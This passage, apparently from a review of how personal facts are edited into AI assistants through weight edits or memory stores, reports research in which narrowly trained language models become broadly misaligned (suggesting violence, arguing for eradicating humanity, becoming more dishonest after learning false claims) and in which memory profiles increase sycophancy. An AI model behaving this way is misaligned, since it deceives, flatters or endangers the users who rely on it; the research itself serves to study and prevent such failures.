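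A conventional test showed almost none of this. The test compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word after each statement. Across the 135 categories, these probabilities changed by an average of about 1.5 percentage points. On statements about maximising one's impact on the world, for example, agreement fell by 0.6 points. Yet according to the confirmed description, the edited model's full answers to these statements typically endorsed spending all available resources on ambitious goals, while the unedited model's answers stressed practical limits.

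Two checks suggest that the audit does not just produce false positives. In every run where the researchers prompted a model to adopt one of 36 known personas, at least one confirmed description identified the persona. When they compared an ordinary model with one trained to forget Harry Potter, they confirmed no differences on the personality statements.

The evidence is stronger for some of the three themes than for others. The drift towards Albania has an obvious source in the edit about Tirana. Another edit named Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic, although none mentioned Belarus. The ethical change is harder to establish because a description usually combines several differences. The second model may have identified the edited answers by their clinical tone alone, without using the remark about deception, and Pope and colleagues did not test the themes separately. The average ranking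 score of 0.63 also indicates a tendency that the second model often could not detect in a single answer.

The numbers also depend on the judge. The researchers' chosen judge confirmed an average of 29.3 descriptions across the three sets of prompts, compared with 16.7 for GPT-5 nano and 14.0 for a Gemini model. In separate runs on the personality statements, the Gemini model confirmed between 9 and 29 of 135. The audit samples typical answers, so it can miss rare failures. It also included no model with equally large random changes to its weights, which would have helped to separate the effect of the edits' content from the effect of changing the weights at all.

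Pope and colleagues call their starting model a base model, which normally means a text predictor that has not had the further training that makes it an assistant. Such a model starts without a consistent way of behaving. A trained assistant might resist these changes better, or its conduct might worsen more because it was better to begin with.

### Emergent misalignment

Much larger changes in conduct have come from harmful training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Misalignment means conduct that conflicts with what people want from the model, such as deceiving or harming them.

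The effect was broad but far from universal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of faulty code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The effect therefore seemed to depend on what the code implied about its author's intentions as well as on the code itself.

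Researchers still dispute why such narrow training spreads so far. One explanation is that the model already contains a representation of reckless or malicious speakers, which harmful training activates. Nadaf looked for this representation in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference between the model's internal vectors had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf measured this difference in four areas, including medicine and code, and the resulting directions overlapped far more than random ones would.

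Nadaf then trained the model to give bad advice while removing these directions from its internal vectors at every step. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without any harmful training, raised misalignment from 0% to as much as 45.4%.

This is strong evidence that the directions matter, but along with the drop to zero, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, with that score falling from 90.2% to 0%. A model that never learned the narrow lesson can't generalise from it. When Nadaf removed the directions only after training, about 36% of the misalignment disappeared. All these results come from one model.

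In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation, in which a model carries its training over to whatever resembles it. They reject the idea that the model adopts a generally evil character. They measured how far each of 822 user prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's internal vectors. After harmful training, nearer prompts received more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for models without the harmful training. When the researchers instead instructed models to act evil, they found no consistent pattern of this kind.

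Format affected misalignment too. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also found no single direction shared by all misaligned models. Removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3% in a model trained on bad medical advice.

The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Nadaf's best evidence that separately trained models change in the same way comes from three models trained on medical, financial and sports advice. Li and colleagues also found high similarity between models trained on advice, and found low similarity only when they compared these with models trained on code. Harmful training could spread through the reckless-speaker directions, while each question's distance from the training data determines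 how strongly the training affects the model's answer.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment usually increased as a model learned its narrow data more thoroughly. They tried several learning-rate schedules but found no version of the model that had learned the data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. The original model's internal vectors for a question explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in how misaligned the answers were after training.

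In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have tested each explanation on a different mix of models and data, so nobody can yet choose between them. They trained eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception and sycophancy. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways. A single misalignment score would therefore be a poor guide to whether a personal model had started to flatter its user.

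### Whether harmless data can do the same

Most of these results came from training on data meant to be harmful, and harmless data usually has much less effect. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with good answers and found almost no misalignment. In one of Nadaf's experiments, training on a mixture of bad data from four areas produced misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a matching harmless mixture.

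Even a harmless preference can carry some risk. Li and colleagues trained models on a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and this caused misalignment. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers that people had written on a public forum. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. Further training may in itself weaken the good conduct that earlier training instilled. However, training on odd tastes or thousands of forum answers is very different from a single request for gentle feedback.

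### Training a model to state what it represents as false

Edits to facts raise a related problem, because they can make a model give answers that conflict with what it learned before. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this conflict affects the model's wider conduct. The researchers trained Qwen3.6 27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. None of the answers had harmful content. They were sorted into five levels, from slightly wrong to absurd. A trivia answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid at the lowest level and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the highest.

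Models trained on slightly wrong mathematics gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions, while those trained on the most wrong mathematics did so for more than 60%. In all four areas, misalignment increased with how strongly the original model disbelieved the training answers, with correlations above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. The models lost little general ability. As a control, the researchers trained the same model on correct answers to questions from the same areas.

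The second experiment comes closer to an edit. It changed one public fact at a time, such as the result of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The researchers chose 12 facts the model already firmly believed. For each, they prepared three sets of training answers using different instructions, then removed the instructions before training.

| Training answers | Instructions for writing them | Effect on unrelated questions |
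|---|---|---|
| True | State the real outcome with confidence | No increase in concerning answers |
| Instructed-false | Answer incorrectly, using a given false claim, and never admit it | Misalignment, strongest where the model still represented the true fact |
| Immersive-false | Describe a coherent world in which the claim is true | Less misalignment than the instructed version for 11 of 12 facts |

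The researchers used a probe like those of Slocum and colleagues to measure what a trained model still represented as true. Every model trained on the instructed-false answers stated the false claim. The more strongly the probe indicated that a model still represented the truth, the more misaligned the model was, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on the two sets of questions. Pluto was an exception, with more misalignment than the probe predicted.

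Filters for harmful text would have missed almost all of this data. Two such filters flagged at most about 2% of the answers in any false set, compared with at least three quarters of the answers in sets of openly bad medical or financial advice.

The results fit the idea that a model becomes more broadly dishonest when it asserts things it represents as false, but they do not prove it. The instructed-false answers came from a model that had been told to mislead and to hide it, and their wording may carry traces of those instructions. A simple word-count classifier told the two false versions apart 89% of the time, though it did little better than chance on a fact it had not seen. The absurd answers in the first experiment also suggest an author acting in bad faith, much as insecure code does. In both experiments, the answers that the model disbelieved more strongly may also have given stronger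 hints of the author's bad faith.

### What this means for facts about a user

If conflict with an earlier belief causes the misalignment, then training a language model on "Mara lives in Portland" should do little harm, even if the statement is false, because the model has no earlier belief about where Mara lives. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test this prediction. They dropped every candidate fact on which the model had no firm belief, and they left events after the end of its training data for future work.

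An edit can conflict with earlier training if the weights already contain information about her. Suppose a developer had trained an adapter on her Seattle address and later trained it to answer "Portland". The new answer is true, but it contradicts what the model learned earlier, just as a false answer would. Edit 3 could create a sharper conflict if its wording were changed from "good with money", which does not contradict the missed payments, to "has always paid her rent on time", which does. A model that had learned about the missed payments and then learned to deny them would more closely resemble the models in the experiment.

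How the edit is written may also matter. The immersive version did less damage, which suggests that a short account of why Mara moved would be safer training material than repeated instructions to answer "Portland". Small weight edits may be less safe, because Slocum and colleagues found that they often change a model's direct answer without changing how it treats the fact elsewhere. That kind of mismatch went with the most misalignment here. However, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained only adapters, and Pope and colleagues did not measure whether their edited model still represented the old facts. A test combining the two methods could show whether the edited model's conduct changed because it only half believed the ten facts.

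## Storing the edit outside the weights and retrieving it

If software stores Mara's new city as text, the model's weights don't change, and deleting the text restores the original model. But the new text can conflict with older records about her, and the model may have to resolve the conflict each time it answers.

### Stating the edit in the prompt

With in-context editing, the model can combine the line "Mara lives in Portland" in its prompt with information about Oregon already stored in its weights. This helps explain why in-context editing beat ROME in most of the RippleEdits comparisons. Mara can also read the line, and erasing it stops it from affecting new conversations.

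The computation needed for each answer grows with the number of edits. If a profile held 300 facts of 20 words each, the model would have to process 6,000 words even to suggest a synonym for "happy". Any of those words could also affect the answer, so in-context editing does not guarantee that answers outside E stay the same.

The line may also fail to affect the model's answer when it matters. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* that a model's answers do not always follow the text in its prompt. In the ten-turn test by Huang and colleagues, a preference stated only once soon stopped affecting the answers, so there is good reason to send it again with every request.

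### Testing whether an edit applies

Mitchell and colleagues proposed a system called SERAC, which uses an edit only for questions that seem to concern it. It stores the edits as text and adds two small models to the main one. A scope classifier estimates the probability that a question falls within the scope of each stored edit, and a counterfactual model answers the questions that do. Let z be the edit most likely to concern question x, and β the estimated probability that it does. If f(x) is the main model's answer and h(z, x) the counterfactual model's, the edited system's answer is

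g(x) = h(z, x) if β ≥ 0.5, and g(x) = f(x) otherwise.

When the classifier places a question outside the scope of every edit, the original model receives the original input, so locality is exact, as Huang and colleagues' definition requires. The classifier must make the hard decision about what belongs in E, which it learns to do from labelled examples. For instance, after an edit that makes Boris Johnson prime minister, "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" falls within the scope, although its answer differs from the edited one.

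SERAC has two drawbacks for a personal model. Answers within an edit's scope come from the small counterfactual model, which may contain much less knowledge than the main one. The small model also receives only one edit at a time. If Mara had changed both her home and her office, it would answer a question about her commute using only one of the changes.

SERAC can also store opinions. Mitchell and colleagues gave a small chat model the edit "Topic: bananas, Sentiment: negative". Its replies had been enthusiastic about bananas, but after the edit they described bananas as too sweet. One reply mentioned an allergy that wasn't in the edit, so a stored opinion can lead a model to invent reasons for it.

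Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, moved the test for whether an edit applies inside the model. GRACE attaches a codebook of corrections to one layer. Each entry has a key (the internal vector that the edited question produced), a value (a vector trained to lead to the right answer) and a radius. If a new question produces a vector within the radius of the nearest key, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value; otherwise it leaves the output unchanged.

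Suppose an existing entry has a radius of 3, new entries also start at 3, and a new edit's vector lies 4 units from the existing key. The two regions would overlap. If both edits have the same answer, GRACE enlarges the existing radius to 6 and uses one entry for both. If the answers differ, it creates a second entry and sets both radii to 2, half the distance between the keys.

Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to make 1,000 edits to a small question-answering model. The model then scored 0.96 on the edited questions, and its score on its original test fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. Fine-tuning on the same edits gave 0.82 on the edited questions and 0.56 on the original test. After 1,392 edits to GPT-2 XL, the model predicted ordinary web text as well as before with GRACE and clearly worse with ROME.

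A GRACE entry is easy to switch off but harder to delete cleanly. In the question-answering test, 137 entries covered the 1,000 edits, or about seven each, so deleting one entry would usually undo several edits. Deletion also would not restore a neighbouring radius that GRACE had reduced, unless the software kept a history. GRACE also relies on similar vectors, so it is a poor fit for many required changes. For example, Edit 1 would affect a question about the price of a bicycle only if that question produced nearly the same vector as "Where does Mara live?"

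### Looking up one fact at a time

The researchers who built MQuAKE proposed a system called MeLLo for questions that depend on several facts. It stores edits as plain sentences and works through a question in a loop:

1. The language model writes the next simple question it needs to answer.
2. It gives a provisional answer from its own knowledge.
3. The software retrieves the stored edit closest to that simple question.
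4. If the edit contradicts the provisional answer, the model adopts the edit. Otherwise it keeps its answer and moves on.

To find the capital of Mara's state, MeLLo would first retrieve her city, Portland, from the stored edits, then keep the model's own answers that Portland is in Oregon and that Oregon's capital is Salem. It works out these consequences for each question, so nobody has to store them in advance. But this takes several model calls per question, and one bad retrieval can make the final answer wrong. If each of three lookups independently succeeded 90% of the time, all three would succeed only about 73% of the time.

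MQuAKE's questions also make clear which facts to look up. But when Mara asks "When should I leave for work?", the answer depends on where she lives, which her question doesn't mention, so the model may never write the simple question that would retrieve her edit.

### What memory stores do when a fact changes

Memory frameworks such as Mem0, Zep and LangMem automate in-context editing. When a user says something new, a language model condenses it into a record, and the software may compare that record with similar ones and replace or mark the old ones. Retrieving only a few records for each question keeps the prompt short, but both the comparison and the retrieval can go wrong.

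*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured both problems with 468 public facts that had changed, such as someone's employer or sports team. A store that kept every statement and searched by similarity ranked an outdated one first for 53% of questions. Old and new statements match a question like "Which team does she play for now?" about equally well.

Putting the newest matching record first raised the share of questions with a current record at the top from 46.4% to 92.5%. The answers did not improve as much, because the outdated records were still in the prompt. With five records in the prompt, the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5 14B fell from 55.8% to 32.9% after the reordering. GLM-4.6 improved only from 61.1% to 67.7%.

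Murshed then compared two stores that returned the same top record for every question. Qwen2.5 14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly when the store had removed outdated versions of records, and 32.7% when outdated versions appeared further down the list. Showing each record's year raised accuracy with the second store to 98.3%. For facts that directly replace each other, dates in the prompt therefore prevent most of these errors, provided the dates are right.

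Existing systems do not always use the information they store. Graphiti, the software behind Zep, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search did not use these marks. Qwen2.5 14B answered 59.3% of questions correctly from the default search results, and 89.3% when Murshed ranked valid records first.

Murshed also rebuilt a published method called ERASE, which has a language model keep, rewrite or delete each of the five stored facts closest to a new one. Qwen2.5 14B, making these decisions, sometimes deleted facts about people the new statement did not mention, so an edit can affect unrelated facts even when the weights don't change. For 13.3% of the facts tested, no version appeared in the search results afterwards.

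### Changes that nobody announces

Dates help much less when the new statement does not directly contradict the old one. For example, a user might tell the assistant that she cycles to work every day and, months later, that she has broken her leg. Both statements are true, but the assistant should stop planning her week around cycling.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 such scenarios. Half are direct conflicts, where both statements concern the same matter. In one, a user who said she lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The other half are propagated conflicts, where a change in one matter undermines a belief about another, as with the broken leg and the commute.

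Language models wrote the scenarios, and human experts reviewed and edited them. The researchers placed the two statements in separate conversations and surrounded them with unrelated ones, up to a total of 150,000 tokens, or word fragments. They then tested each scenario with three questions:

- A **status question** is whether the old belief still holds: "Does the user still commute by cycling?"
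- A **loaded question** assumes that it does: "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"
- An **open-ended question** mentions neither statement: "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?"

A language model judged each system's 1,200 answers. In a separate check, it agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems. All the memory frameworks used GPT-4o-mini as their language model.

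| System | Status (direct / propagated) | Loaded (direct / propagated) | Open-ended (direct / propagated) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
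| Mem0 | 17.0 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Zep | 10.0 / 3.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 19.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model tested, at 55.2%. Of the five existing memory frameworks, only LightMem scored above 10%, and only LightMem beat GPT-4o-mini with the conversations in its prompt. Propagated conflicts were harder than direct ones for nearly every system. Models that recognised a change did not always act on it. Qwen3.5 27B correctly answered 76% of status questions about direct conflicts, but only 39% of open-ended questions about them.

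The very low scores on loaded questions may exaggerate the problem. A model asked for a maintenance plan may treat the bicycle as part of its instructions, and Chao and colleagues acknowledge that their scores partly reflect how models follow instructions. Some scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user used to the pace of life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The benchmark treats this as proof that the user has moved, but the user might be on holiday, so a careful assistant would ask.

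### Retrieved but not used

LightMem's results help separate failures to retrieve the new evidence from failures to use it. On open-ended questions, LightMem retrieved the new evidence in 67.8% of cases, but 78.6% of the answers in those cases still failed. Out of 400 questions, the model received the new evidence about 271 times and answered well in about 58 of those cases. On loaded questions, 99% of the answers failed even though LightMem had retrieved the new evidence.

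Part of the problem arose when LightMem stored the new statement. The three existing records it ranked as most similar included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those outdated records for an update. Both versions stayed in the store, and the model had to choose between them for every question. Chao and colleagues found that when two Qwen models read the full conversations, correct answers tended to go with more attention to the new conversation relative to the old one. This correlation does not prove that attention caused the better answers.

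### Mara's move in a memory store

Edit 1 is easier than most STALE scenarios in one respect, because Mara states the change outright. Her store replaces "Lives in Seattle" with "Lives in Portland", which removes the direct conflict. Any remaining conflicts are propagated. The table traces five other invented records that the edit leaves unchanged.

| Surviving record | What ought to happen to it | Possible wrong advice |
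|---|---|---|
| Takes the light rail to work from Capitol Hill | The assistant should ask how she gets to work now | "Leave at 8:10 to catch your usual train" |
| Can spend $1,100 on a bicycle, including 10% sales tax | The limit stays and the tax goes | A $1,050 bicycle is too expensive |
| Likes running around Green Lake before breakfast | The habit may stay, but the place is in Seattle | A morning run at Green Lake |
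| Sees a dentist in Seattle every six months | Nothing, unless she changes dentist | None, if she still goes there |
| Enjoys Korean films | Nothing | None |

If Mara asks when to leave for work, the light rail record closely resembles her question. "Lives in Portland" contains nothing about work or travel, so the software may not retrieve it. The model would then receive a consistent but outdated account of her commute. Even if the software retrieves both records, the model still has to detect the conflict between them, and LightMem's results suggest it will often fail to.

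The bicycle record causes a less obvious error. Adding 10% tax to $1,050 gives $1,155, which exceeds Mara's limit. In Oregon she would pay $1,050 and have $50 left. The assistant could know that Oregon has no sales tax and still give the wrong answer, because the record includes the tax in her budget.

Deleting every record that mentions Seattle would remove the record of her dentist, whom she may have kept, and miss the bicycle budget, which does not name the city.

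### Settling conflicts when a record arrives

Chao and colleagues also built CUPMem, which looks for these consequences as soon as new information arrives. CUPMem sorts its records into predefined areas of life, such as location and commuting. After a change, it searches the area directly concerned, other areas the change might affect, and any other records that look similar. A language model then decides whether to keep each old record, replace it, mark it as stale, or mark the current situation as unknown. When the user later asks a question, the answering model is allowed to rely only on records that are still active.

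GPT-4o-mini scored 68.0% on STALE with CUPMem and 8.7% without it. On loaded questions, CUPMem scored 78.0% for direct conflicts and 75.0% for propagated ones, while the other memory frameworks scored 1.5% or less. Its open-ended scores were much lower, at 32.0% and 43.0%, so it can block an outdated assumption and still fail to give good advice based on the new situation. CUPMem cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem, and it depends on its designers having listed the relevant areas of life.

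A store could instead record which facts depend on which. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, which finds possible links between records and has a language model test each one. For Mara, the model would judge whether she would still take the light rail from Capitol Hill if she no longer lived in Seattle and everything else stayed the same. If the link is strict, StateGraph marks the commute record as stale, but if a link is weak, as with the dentist, it marks the record only as uncertain. It also keeps a record that has independent support, much as Abe kept his belief about Ms. Smith's vote.

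Wang and colleagues wrote 50 test cases. In 40 of them, a change affects other records through one or more steps, and the main score covers only these 40. It combines how many outdated records a system finds with how many of its choices are right:

| System | One step | Two steps | Three or more steps | Valid records wrongly dropped | Outdated records missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 65.1 | 47.2 | 30.8 | 17.2% | 44.1% |
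| CUPMem (rebuilt) | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 | 10.6% | 29.6% |
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 | 5.2% | 10.8% |

When the researchers removed the check for independent support, StateGraph wrongly dropped 21.0% of valid records instead of 5.2%. These results are preliminary because the same team designed the system and the cases, ran no significance tests, and had only 10 to 15 cases at each distance. StateGraph's large advantage in the researchers' own test almost disappeared on STALE itself, where StateGraph scored 52.0% and the rebuilt CUPMem scored 51.7%, both with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

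CUPMem did better in *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which turned STALE's propagated conflicts into a task about an agent rejoining a team. CUPMem scored 80.6% on a subset of these conflicts, compared with 58.9% for the paper's own method, which checks old records only when the agent returns, but it used about four times as many tokens, nearly two million per case. These scores are not comparable with those on the original STALE questions. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% on propagated conflicts in *TRACE*'s version without any special method, whereas the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on the original questions.

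### Checking the answer before sending it

CUPMem's low open-ended scores suggest that a well-kept store is not enough. Sun and He's StateAuditor, introduced in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (August 2026), therefore checks the answer itself.

A system can check a draft answer by extracting each claim and comparing it with the records, but this can miss an outdated fact that the answer depends on without stating. For example, "Leave at 8:10" may depend on an outdated fact about Seattle without mentioning the city. When GPT-5.5 checked drafts this way, it found the outdated assumption for 88% of status questions and all the loaded questions, but for only 38% of the open-ended ones.

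StateAuditor also checks in the opposite direction. It starts from the facts that have changed and tests whether the draft fits each new value:

1. It retrieves dated statements by the user and has a language model draft an answer.
2. It lists the draft's assumptions and builds a timeline of what has changed in the user's life.
3. A model proposes specific changes, such as "Seattle to Portland", and quotes evidence for the old and new values.
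4. Ordinary code checks that each quotation matches a single stored record and that the new record is later than the old one.
5. If the draft depends on an old value, a model rewrites it and briefly tells the user about the change. If the current value is unclear, the model answers and then asks the user.

The main comparison covered all 400 STALE scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the drafts. The earlier version of StateAuditor lacked the third and fourth steps.

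| Question and conflict | Retrieval only | Earlier version | StateAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, direct | 0.615 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Status, propagated | 0.290 | 0.675 | 0.630 |
| Loaded, direct | 0.215 | 0.745 | 0.805 |
| Loaded, propagated | 0.125 | 0.575 | 0.620 |
| Open-ended, direct | 0.635 | 0.725 | 0.805 |
| Open-ended, propagated | 0.490 | 0.600 | 0.755 |
| Overall | 0.395 | 0.686 | 0.736 |

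The five-point gain was statistically significant, and a judge from another model family found a similar gain. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the proposed changes, scored 0.692, so the extra computing explains little of the improvement. Another version scored 0.879, but it could see all three questions about a scenario at once, which a real assistant could not.

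StateAuditor scored 0.736 and CUPMem scored 68.0%, but the two systems used different language models and different judges, and nobody has tested them side by side on the full benchmark. The difference in scores therefore does not show that checking drafts works better than CUPMem's method.

In several settings, the new steps brought no gain:

- **Status questions.** The overall score did not improve, and for propagated conflicts it fell from 0.675 to 0.630.
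- **A harder test set.** On 120 scenarios written by Claude, StateAuditor proposed repairs but did not significantly improve accuracy.
- **Changes the store already listed.** On a benchmark of changing preferences, accuracy rose from 0.308 to 0.458. A control without the proposed changes reached 0.417, and the remaining difference was not significant.
- **The code that checks quotations and dates.** Removing it left accuracy practically unchanged, because the model rarely proposed a badly supported change. It still gives developers a record of why StateAuditor altered an answer.

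StateAuditor also changes answers that are already fine. It rewrote the answers in 80% of the examples with no outdated fact, mostly by asking the user to confirm something. Judges considered most of these questions unnecessary. Sun and He recommend a repair-only version for settings where such questions would be a burden. That version scored 0.723 and rewrote the answers in 3% of the examples without conflicts. The full system costs about 11 cents per question and delays the answer by about five seconds on average.

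### Memories that intrude

Even an up-to-date record can cause spillover if the assistant uses it in an answer where it isn't relevant. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, January 2026) tests for this with 1,700 questions based on the long conversation histories of 20 people. In 318 questions, the topic has nothing to do with the user's interests. For example, a user who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, and an answer that mentioned cooking would lose points. Another 100 questions look related to the user's memories but are not about them. Of the rest, 882 test whether the assistant keeps reusing the same details, and 400 test sycophancy.

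Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1% across all the models and memory systems tested. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini. Higher scores mean fewer intrusions. The last column comes from LoCoMo, a separate test of how well an assistant recalls facts from long conversations.

| Memory | Unrelated questions | Seemingly related questions | Varied answers | Overall | Recall (LoCoMo) |
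|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 | 83.1 | Not reported |
| Simple retrieval | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 56.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 56.0 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 40.5 | 56.8 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 54.7 | 41.9 | 77.9 |

A model without memories scores almost perfectly on the first two sets because it has no memories to mention, so comparing the memory systems is more informative. Simple retrieval caused the least intrusion, while MemOS had the best recall and one of the lowest overall scores. Mem0 did poorly on both tests, so intrusion is not just a side effect of good recall.

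The memory systems retrieved records even when none was relevant, and the models gave each word of those records more than twice as much attention as each word of the question. Better similarity scores would not solve this, because the records that MemU retrieved for the seemingly related questions were similar to those questions, with an average similarity of about 80%.

Hu and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model answered. The more effective ones raised the OP-Bench score by up to 20% but often reduced recall, by up to 8.5%. Those that preserved recall raised the score by at most 6.7%. For Mara, a strict filter might keep Portland out of an answer about French history but also out of one about her commute, where it is relevant. The models tested are now old, so current assistants may judge relevance better.

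### Weights, retrieval or both

The two places for an edit fail in different ways, and storing it in both combines some strengths and some weaknesses.

| | In the weights | In retrieved text | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | The edit can change answers about other subjects, in ways that are hard to see | The weights stay intact, but a record can intrude on an unrelated answer | Either kind of spillover can occur |
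| Required changes | Small edits often miss them, while broader training reaches more of them | The model can work them out if it receives the right records and no outdated ones | Text can supply what the weights miss, unless the two disagree |
| Persistence | The edit survives long conversations but not a change of model | The record survives a change of model but has no effect when retrieval misses it | The weights can cover for a missed retrieval |
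| Deletion | The developer has to restore or retrain weights | The software has to remove the record and everything derived from it | The developer has to do both |

Edits stored as text have a larger advantage in persistence over weight edits than the experiments suggest, because developers regularly replace their models. A sentence in a memory store carries over to the new model, but an edit to the old model's weights does not. A trained SERAC editor can also work with several models, because it never changes their weights.

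Information is easier to delete from text than from weights, but the software still has to identify what the user wants forgotten. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how the timing of their metformin doses has changed. The assistant needs the outdated records to answer, but should ignore them when the user asks when to take the next dose. It should never use a detail that the user has asked it to forget. The researchers tested two checks that judged records from their text alone. When limited to blocking at most 1% of the records an answer needed, neither check detected the forbidden ones. A store should therefore label a record as outdated or deleted when the user makes the edit.

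The memory also has to keep track of sources. *Always-On Agents* describes a study which found that keeping an outdated conclusion without its source can be worse than having no memory, because the assistant repeats the conclusion confidently and has no way to correct it.

In *PersonaEdit*, combining weights and text predicted survey answers better than the prompt alone, but the opinions did not change during the experiment. If Mara's address were in both an adapter and a memory store, updating the stored record would leave the old city, Seattle, in the adapter. The assistant could then give the right city when the software retrieved the record and Seattle when it did not, so Mara would see the error come and go without having changed anything.

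## How a flattering profile changes the model's answers

An assistant can retrieve every record correctly and still give bad advice if the user has rewritten its account of her. Mara's Edit 3 replaces "missed three rent payments this year" with "good with money". This removes a reason for caution from the model's input and adds a favourable description that the model may go along with.

### The same loan with three profiles

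Suppose Mara asks whether she should take a car loan that costs $450 a month for five years. The answers in this table are invented to illustrate how her profile might affect the advice.

| What the profile contains | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| "Missed three rent payments this year" | "After three missed rent payments, $450 a month looks risky. What caused them, and has that changed?" |
| Nothing about her finances | "That depends on your income, rent and savings. Have you had trouble paying any bills lately?" |
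| "Good with money" | "You manage your money well, so $450 a month should be fine. Compare interest rates before you sign." |

Without the record, the assistant can no longer give a specific warning, but it can still ask a general question that would bring out the same fact. The flattering line may keep it from asking, so Edit 3 could lead to worse advice than simply deleting the record.

Some change in the advice would be reasonable, because the line carries a little information. Suppose that 10% of borrowers would struggle with such a loan, and that 60% of those who would struggle call themselves good with money, compared with 80% of the others. The chance that a borrower who gives this description would struggle is then

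(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 7.7%.

With these invented figures, the description should lower the estimated risk from 10% to 7.7%, which is too small a drop to justify no longer asking about unpaid bills.

Research on investment advice suggests that models may give such descriptions too much weight. According to *One Size Fits None* (2026), models based their recommendations mainly on how much risk clients said they could tolerate, while age, income and the need for ready cash had little effect. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that a model recommended holding less in stocks when the prompt's writer had lower financial literacy. Neither study tested loans or stored profiles.

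### Memory profiles and personal advice

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested memory profiles drawn from real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot their ordinary questions, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten scenarios based on posts from a Reddit forum where readers judge who is at fault in a conflict. In all ten, the readers had blamed the person who wrote the post. Each scenario ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?"

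The models answered without context, with a student's full conversation, or with a memory profile that a language model had distilled from that conversation. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted one as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the user had done something wrong. In a sample of 300 answers, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human judges 81.5% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
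|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

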